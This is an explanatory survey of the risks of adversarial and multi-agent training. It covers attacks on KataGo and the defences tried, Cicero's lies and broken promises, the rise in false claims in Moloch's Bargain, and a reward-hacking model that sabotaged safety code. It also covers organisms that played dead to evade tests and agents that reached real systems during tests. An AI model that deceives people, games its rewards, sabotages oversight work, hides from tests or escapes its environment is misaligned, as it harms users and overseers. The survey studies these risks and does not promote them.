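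The attack sometimes failed. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversarial wrestler learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two other victims. Attacks on four-legged "ants" mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an ant has fewer joints to put in confusing positions, though an ant is also harder to topple. But Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, successfully attacked policies that had few observations and could see everything relevant, so having little to observe does not guarantee safety.

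Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner retrained only against this blocker lost its ability to deal with a normal one, and new adversaries beat the retrained runners at least as often as before. These new adversaries physically blocked the runner by lying where it would trip over them.

### The attack on KataGo

The humanoids were not very skilled, so their weakness might have been a beginner's weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did, and it plays far better than any human. The attack worked as follows:

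1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trains only on its own turns, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run this network on any position but could not see its weights.
3. The adversary begins against an early, weak KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or one that searches more.

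The first adversary won on a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and it exploited a more serious weakness.

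In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before.

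The table shows how often the adversary beat the unpatched KataGo. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search helps but is not a practical solution, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

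The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. The result is a cycle in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Under Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top model of games, cycles should become rare among strong players, but this one extends from amateurs to a superhuman program.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the method against several other top programs, since a person who understands it can adapt it to a new opponent. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero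 and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those programs, because it still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

### How far the defences held

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when that network was limited to 32 visits. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

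Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences.

| Defence | Against known attacks | Against new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% at 512 visits and 65% at 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Not reported separately | Lost 56% at 65,536 visits |
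| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits to one attacker; lost 81% at 512 and 4% at 4,096 to another |
| A different type of network | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 91% came from an attack that led KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. This attack did not use rings, and it became much weaker when KataGo searched more.

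The nine rounds were an arms race in which the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final defender did better than the other defences against one new attacker, which hardly ever won when the defender searched deeply. But the ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defender, still won 42% of games when the defender used a very high search setting.

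For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from the convolutional networks that Go programs usually use. These networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might fail to follow a large ring. They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it by self-play to about the level of a top human. The transformer still had the weakness. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, although the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally, or disappear in a larger transformer.

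Each defence made attacks more difficult, and the adversarial training worked well against the attacks used in that training. However, KataGo did not learn a general way to defend rings of stones. The rings in successive attacks differ in size, position and what they enclose, but a person who has learned to defend one can defend them all. The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

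Part of the difficulty is the computation needed to find attacks. In the nine-round arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limits how many attacks a defender can practise against. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation to find weaknesses. It uses quality-diversity search to look for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an attacker.

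A defence may also look stronger than it is because its attackers are weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared 432 attackers, all produced by one method with different settings, against six defended agents. The strongest attackers against one agent were mostly different from the strongest against another. Developers therefore need to train attackers specifically against the defence they want to test. They may also need to vary the number of attackers. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a defence failed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

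League training and PSRO are obvious candidates for making a Go program more robust. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in a test on the fighting game Street Fighter, both methods produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but newly trained attackers still won more than half their games against every policy tested.

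### When the stranger is a teammate

An agent competing against people can often do well while knowing little about them, because their mistakes help it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks an option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks an option that gives both players 8 points if the person responds correctly, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1.

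Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and serve the soup on a plate, earning a shared reward for each delivery. Some agents trained by self-play or in a population of similar agents. Another trained with a model that imitated people. The researchers built this model from about half of the roughly 16 human games they had recorded for each kitchen.

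The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a separate imitation of human play, made from different recordings. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best in two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agents' habits.

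Some agents trained by self-play learned simple habits that failed with unfamiliar partners. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, so it stood waiting for soup while its partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected everyone to move in one direction and kept bumping into people who came the other way. Racing drones that trained together had similar trouble with unfamiliar rivals.

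Carroll and colleagues mention the possibility that a training partner's resemblance to people matters less than the range of situations the agent practises in, because a clumsy model of a person produces more variety than a skilled copy of the agent does. They thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchen layouts.

### Varied partners and varied places

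In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) varied environments and partners separately in four games. These were Overcooked, a simple version of capture the flag, a traffic game where players must avoid collisions, and a game where players share apples that stop growing back if they pick too many.

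Researchers first trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 maps and tested them on 100 new ones. With about 1,000 training maps, agents in all four games scored almost the same on new maps as on familiar ones. The capture the flag ratings show both the benefit and a possible disadvantage.

| Training maps | Elo rating on a map they all trained on | Elo rating on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
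| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

Training on more maps always improved the agents' performance on new maps, but beyond 100 training maps they got worse on the familiar one. Agents trained on a single map performed worst even on that map. McKee and colleagues suggest that some single maps are too large for an untrained agent to find any reward, while a set of maps is likely to include easier ones.

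The researchers then kept to one map and varied the number of agents that trained together. Behavior was more varied in larger populations, as measured by how often two agents would act differently in the same situation. In capture the flag, the agents' rating rose from 751 for self-play to 936 for a population of two, 1,123 for eight and 1,145 for sixteen. On the usual Elo scale, agents from a population of two would beat self-play agents about 74% of the time, but agents from a population of sixteen would beat those from a population of eight only 53% of the time. Larger populations also helped in Overcooked, but made no significant difference in the traffic and apple games. The unfamiliar players in these tests were other agents trained by similar methods, so people or adversaries might be harder to deal with.

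Training with varied partners and in varied environments seems to work better than either alone. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a population of agents by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with every agent in that population. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner. When 73 people played with it and five other types of agent in two kitchens, it scored highest. In 100 new kitchens, agents that had trained with varied partners in only one kitchen failed almost completely.

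Training in varied settings was not enough on its own either. In a simpler game, where two players score by going to the same place, an agent trained by self-play in many settings did only about half as well as the new agent when paired with a new partner in a new setting. Carroll and colleagues were therefore right that a wider range of situations would help, but self-play can still leave agents with habits that new partners don't share.

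### How much do the failures matter?

Much of the evidence supports training these agents with more varied opponents or partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an Overcooked agent that had learned several different conventions scored higher with ordinary players than an expert human partner did. But variety helps most when some of the training opponents resemble the unfamiliar one. *PoolFlip* (2025), a study of simulated computer security, found that training against a pool of attackers carried over best to new attackers with similar timing.

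The goal of training also limits the variety of partners an agent meets. If onion soup is the quickest way to score, a population trained for score will contain only cooks who make onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows such an agent spoiling the plan of a person who wanted to make tomato soup. Training with hostile partners does not easily solve this problem, because a partner can always lower a shared score by refusing to work, which teaches the agent nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) proposes a method that rules out this sabotage and reports that the resulting agents cope better with different partners.

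Humans have blind spots too. TD-Gammon exposed one in the opening play of backgammon experts, and KataGo's many users apparently missed its weakness for about three years. The comparison with KataGo is not entirely fair, because nobody has trained an opponent for millions of games against a fixed copy of a professional Go player. But people can correct a mistake once somebody points it out. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo still lost rings after more than a year of practice.

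For some uses, the weakness hardly matters. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo to measure the tension in a position, and in its tests the overall pattern stayed much the same across different amounts of search. Players reviewing their own games with KataGo have no reason to steer it into a ring. If a program makes a disastrous mistake in one ordinary game in a million, its average strength is a good guide to its usefulness. But an opponent who knows how to cause the mistake could do so in nearly every game, so average strength is a poor guide in activities such as automated trading, where other people can profit from finding the program's mistakes.

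## What dangers do adversarial training environments create?

The weaknesses described so far make an agent lose, but training against rivals can also cause harm when the agent wins. It may have learned to win by aggression or deception, it may do things nobody predicted, and its actions may affect people and computers outside the training environment. These dangers are separate, so a predictable agent can still be deceptive, and an honest one can still damage a real system by mistake.

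### Aggression over scarce apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. Picking an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

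After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

A simple calculation shows why scarcity matters. Suppose an agent can pick at most c apples per step and λ apples grow back per step. It gets min(c, λ/2) if it shares them equally with a rival and min(c, λ) if it is alone, so each step of the rival's absence is worth

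min(c, λ) − min(c, λ/2)

If c and λ are both 0.2, removing the rival for 25 steps gains the agent 2.5 apples. If λ is 0.4 instead, the agent is already picking as fast as it can, and removing the rival gains it nothing.

Leibo and colleagues describe Gathering as a social dilemma. Let R be each player's payoff if both cooperate, P the payoff if neither does, T the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, and S the payoff for being exploited. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S) gives players a reason not to cooperate. A two-player zero-sum game such as chess cannot meet these conditions, because the players can't both gain by cooperating. Most competition outside games does leave room for cooperation, which adversarial behavior can destroy.

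Their other game, Wolfpack, is also a social dilemma, but it rewards teamwork. Two wolves chase prey, and when one catches it, every wolf nearby receives a reward. Increasing the reward for group captures, or the distance that counted as nearby, made the wolves hunt together more. The same learning method produced aggression or cooperation depending on the rules, so rivalry alone does not determine which traits an agent learns.

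### Did Cicero lie?

Diplomacy players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and they can break their promises. Meta presented its Diplomacy program, Cicero, as a breakthrough for cooperative AI. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

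Cicero's designers tried to make it honest. A planning module chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to, and a language model wrote messages to match them. To train the language model to do this, the designers labelled human messages with the moves they implied, using a model trained on cases where the sender seemed to be telling the truth. During games, Cicero based its messages on the move it planned to make that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this could reveal an attack to its victim, and they added filters to block strategically poor messages.

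Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan at the time and break it ten minutes later.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue that Cicero also made promises it never meant to keep. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues point out that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal before making the promise. In another game, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and afterwards it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. When the journal *Patterns* published the critique, Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception".

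These examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that a program was playing. They extracted promised moves from the messages and checked whether players carried them out.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
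| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this count, Cicero was more reliable than people, but it also sent about twice as many messages per player. Each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game, nearly as many as the 1.4 or so broken by each person. Only about half of the broken commitments the detector flagged were real, and it could not recognise betrayals of a general alliance. People suspected lies in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, although they were very bad at spotting actual lies.

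Cicero probably won mainly through better tactics, and deception may not have helped it much. It won 20 of the 24 games, but people were about twice as successful at persuading one another to change their moves as Cicero was at persuading them. In games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that the best form of communication added only 0.2 territories compared with random messages, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

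Cicero doesn't show that self-play teaches lying. Its language model was trained on 12.9 million messages from people playing Diplomacy, a game in which players often betray each other. When Cicero explained an absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, that looks more like imitation than strategy. Park and colleagues also count Pluribus's bluffs and AlphaStar's feints as deception. These did come from competitive training, but poker players expect bluffs. The more serious question is whether a model trained to win will mislead people who aren't playing a game.

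### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models separately to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts, as follows:

1. The model reads a real product description, candidate biography or news article and writes two messages about it, with its reasoning.
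2. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, say what they think of the messages and choose one.
3. Training makes the more popular message, and the reasoning behind it, more likely. In a second version, the model also learns to predict the readers' comments.

Each message therefore competes with another from the same model, so this resembles self-play in which an audience picks the winner. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the second version of the training.

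| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

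The headline figures make the effect look larger than it is. El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. They also pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3% gain increased Llama's false claims by only 5.7%.

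The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the word "bargain" suggests. Qwen's false product claims rose by 40%, yet it won only 50.5% of its sales contests against the untrained model. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. El and Zou also tested simulated readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Populism and false product claims still rose, but campaign disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

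Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that training on simulated readers can make a model more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them. The simulated readers saw only the messages and couldn't check the facts, so inventing a detail carried no penalty. Real customers can read reviews or return the watch case, so El and Zou suggest that training on real feedback might produce fewer falsehoods.

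### When cheating spreads

A model may also learn to cheat in training and then misbehave elsewhere. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates reward hacking with a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, and so could puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. Hide-and-seek agents did much the same when they exploited errors in the simulated physics.

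In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in tests that had nothing to do with getting a better score. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the other misbehavior, although the model continued to cheat.

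The experiment shows that a loophole in training can affect a model's behaviour outside the task that contains it. It involved no rival, so it is not evidence that competition itself corrupts a model. But competition makes agents more likely to find loopholes, because an agent that finds one gains an advantage over opponents that have not. In a simulated hider or seeker, the result is an odd way of moving boxes, whereas in a language model, training might also change many other behaviours.

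### Does selection favour selfish machines?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour harmful traits even if no one designs a contest. Natural selection acts wherever things compete and vary, and it usually favours species that look after themselves over those that make sacrifices for others. AI systems vary, and companies compete by copying and improving the successful ones. Hendrycks therefore expects the most successful systems to pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

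*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, so a system can have them without a selfish motive. One of its examples is a system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. That system may be trying to help, but people end up with less control.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding animals than like evolution in the wild. Developers choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones. Ecoffet and colleagues give foxes as an example of how well this can work, since breeders tamed them in only 30 generations. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they began reproducing without human supervision, but they do not think market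 competition must produce selfish systems.

Whether a selfish variant takes over depends on how much faster it spreads than an obedient one and on how many selfish systems developers discard. Suppose it spreads 10% faster in each generation. After 50 generations, the ratio of selfish to obedient systems will have grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If developers discard a share q of the selfish systems in each generation, the per-generation growth factor for this ratio becomes 1.1(1 − q). This is less than 1 if q is above about 9%, so even fairly careless breeding would eliminate the selfish variant.

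But developers can discard only the selfish systems they recognise. Park and colleagues describe a researcher who tried to remove digital organisms that replicated too fast by testing them separately. The organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test, so the fast replicators survived. In the model above, the visibly selfish systems would disappear, but q would be close to zero for those that looked obedient during tests.

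People may also choose the wrong traits. El and Zou's simulated customers selected the pitches, much as a breeder selects puppies, and the rate of false claims still rose. A company that wants sales may get a system that misleads its customers, who have no say in how it is trained. Human selection can prevent selfishness, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but only if the people selecting see the harm and have a reason to care about it.

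### The difficulty of predicting a creative process

An open-ended process is valuable because it produces things its designers did not think of, which also makes it hard to know in advance whether those things will be safe. Ecoffet and colleagues identify three levels at which the result can diverge from the designers' wishes:

- **The ideal objective** is what the designers want, such as useful and harmless intelligence.
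- **The explicit incentives** are what the process actually rewards, such as survival or novelty.
- **The agent's incentives** are the drives that a learning agent develops along the way.

Human evolution shows how far an agent's goals can diverge from the incentives that produced them. Selection for reproduction gave people hunger, a useful drive when food was scarce. In rich countries, hunger now contributes to obesity, and people who enjoy sex use contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues consider some of this divergence good, since people also pursue justice and knowledge at the expense of having more children. They therefore think agents from an open-ended process might sometimes benefit from outgrowing the incentives that produced them. Most AI safety research instead aims to keep a system's goals close to those its designers chose.

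Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its behaviour both novel and learnable. If the observer is a safety tester, this means the tester can learn from the system's behaviour as it runs, but later behaviour will always be harder to predict, so the tester can't finish testing before the system starts.

Ordinary testing assumes that the system stays the same. If a fixed system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests, that is one failure in 1,000 uses. But the bound applies only if real use resembles the tests, and a system that keeps learning may change after testing. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) similarly argues that guidance that controls an open-ended system early on may stop working as its objectives and behaviour change, so people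 have to keep updating it.

Still, the important features of a process can be predictable even when its details are not. AlphaZero surprised experts, but only with legal moves on a board. In Core War, separate runs drifted towards similar behaviour, which is disappointing for open-endedness but suggests that outcomes can be predicted. Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying this directly by running a process for a while, copying it several times, and continuing each copy with different random numbers. If the copies end up with similar agents, designers can predict at least the general result.

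Evidence from nature is mixed. The tame foxes suggest that people can steer evolution by choosing among animals they can observe. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did not solve the problem, and they caused great ecological damage that people could not reverse.

### Effects outside the training environment

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in security tests had reached real computer systems outside the tests. Both companies paused some reinforcement-learning training while they improved their safeguards.

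These incidents show that calling something a test environment does not isolate it, though they do not establish that competition caused the agents' behaviour. A car in the Demolition Derby cannot damage anything outside its simulator, because its program controls only simulated steering and pedals. An agent that works with software uses the same commands in a test as on a real network, so only the barriers around the test keep its actions from having real effects.

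Some effects occur because people deliberately use the skill outside the training environment. An agent that has practised finding weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them or help a criminal break in. A drone that has learned to intercept an evasive target could protect an airport or attack another aircraft. El and Zou's models are a more ordinary example, since a seller could use one as soon as training ended.

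### Military competition

Armed forces are obvious customers for agents that learn from opponents. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a Heron Systems program trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program received exact information about the other aircraft, which a real fighter would not have. It could also make head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. A simulated crash only lowers the agent's score, so an agent may learn to take risks that no air force would accept.

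In October 2026, the US Marine Corps announced a wargaming tournament between people and an AI opponent. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that participants will play online in simulations that include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 and is open to service members, government civilians and defence contractors. A language model will help players review their games.

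The company Strategy Robot developed the AI opponent. According to the Marine Corps, the program uses strategic reasoning and computational game theory to adapt its plans instead of following a script. Several methods fit that description, so the program may not have learned by self-play.

The tournament carries little direct physical risk because the AI will command only simulated forces. The greater risk is that people will learn the wrong lessons. If the program wins by exploiting an error in how the software models missiles or radar, players may copy a tactic that would fail at sea. A scoring system that counts destroyed ships but not the danger of a wider war could reward reckless escalation. Any wargame can have such flaws, but a program that searches for winning moves is more likely to find them than a person following military doctrine.

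The format also has the advantage that four months of play gives people time to study the program and look for weaknesses, which AlphaStar's anonymous opponents could not do. Any weaknesses they found would be useful to know about before anyone relied on such a program in a real conflict, where an enemy would have good reason to look for them too.

### Comparing safeguards

Designers can change the rewards, mix in cooperative tasks, isolate the training environment, or test the finished agent's behaviour in new situations. Each measure helps with different dangers.

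**Reward rules** work best when the designers can name a harm and detect it. Sony's penalties made its racing agent less aggressive, and the reward for group captures in Wolfpack encouraged cooperation. Suppose that a false claim raises a sales model's chance of winning by g, that a checker catches the claim with probability d, and that being caught costs c wins. Lying pays if

g > dc

If a lie gains 0.06 and has a 0.6 chance of being caught, any penalty above 0.1 makes lying unprofitable on average. But no penalty deters the kinds of lies that the checker never catches, and training will favour them. In El and Zou's comparison with human judgements, their checker caught eight of ten cases of product misrepresentation but only six of ten of harmful encouragement. They suggest using such checkers during training but warn that no set of individual checkers could cover every kind of misconduct.

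Designers can also penalise an agent for straying from its original or human-like behaviour, as Cicero's designers did during self-play. This may prevent harms that nobody has listed, but El and Zou cite research in which a similar penalty on language models reduced both misconduct and performance. The penalty also restricts the search for new strategies, which is the main reason for using self-play.

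Cooperative tasks give an agent practice in situations where helping others benefits it. The language model trained on Hanabi gained about as much on benchmarks as models trained on competitive games, so adding cooperation doesn't have to make training less useful. But agents that cooperate with each other can still harm outsiders. Wolves that hunt together catch more prey, and Cicero deceived England as part of a partnership with Germany. Training for cooperation therefore has to account for how the agent treats people outside its team as well as its teammates.

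Isolation is the best protection against spill-over because it limits the damage from an agent's actions even when nobody has predicted them. It does not make the agent honest, and its protection ends when someone releases the agent. A realistic environment is also harder to isolate, because the agent may need real software or an internet connection to learn anything useful. Companies can also restrict access to training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

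**Held-out behavioural tests** can reveal traits that the reward missed, if training never uses them. Once it does, a better score may mean only that the agent has learned the test. This can happen even without a reward for passing, as with the digital organisms that played dead, because repeatedly removing whatever fails is a form of training. Tests must also resemble the agent's later work. After Anthropic gave its cheating model further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in some tasks that required it to act on its own.

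People can supplement all of these by choosing which agents to breed or by stopping a dangerous one. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest this, but acknowledge that it becomes too expensive when a process creates thousands of agents. A learned model of human preferences could make most of these choices, though agents could then learn to exploit its mistakes.

Agents that can use real tools have to be isolated first, because even testing their behaviour can be dangerous. The agents that reached real systems in 2026 did so while companies were testing them.
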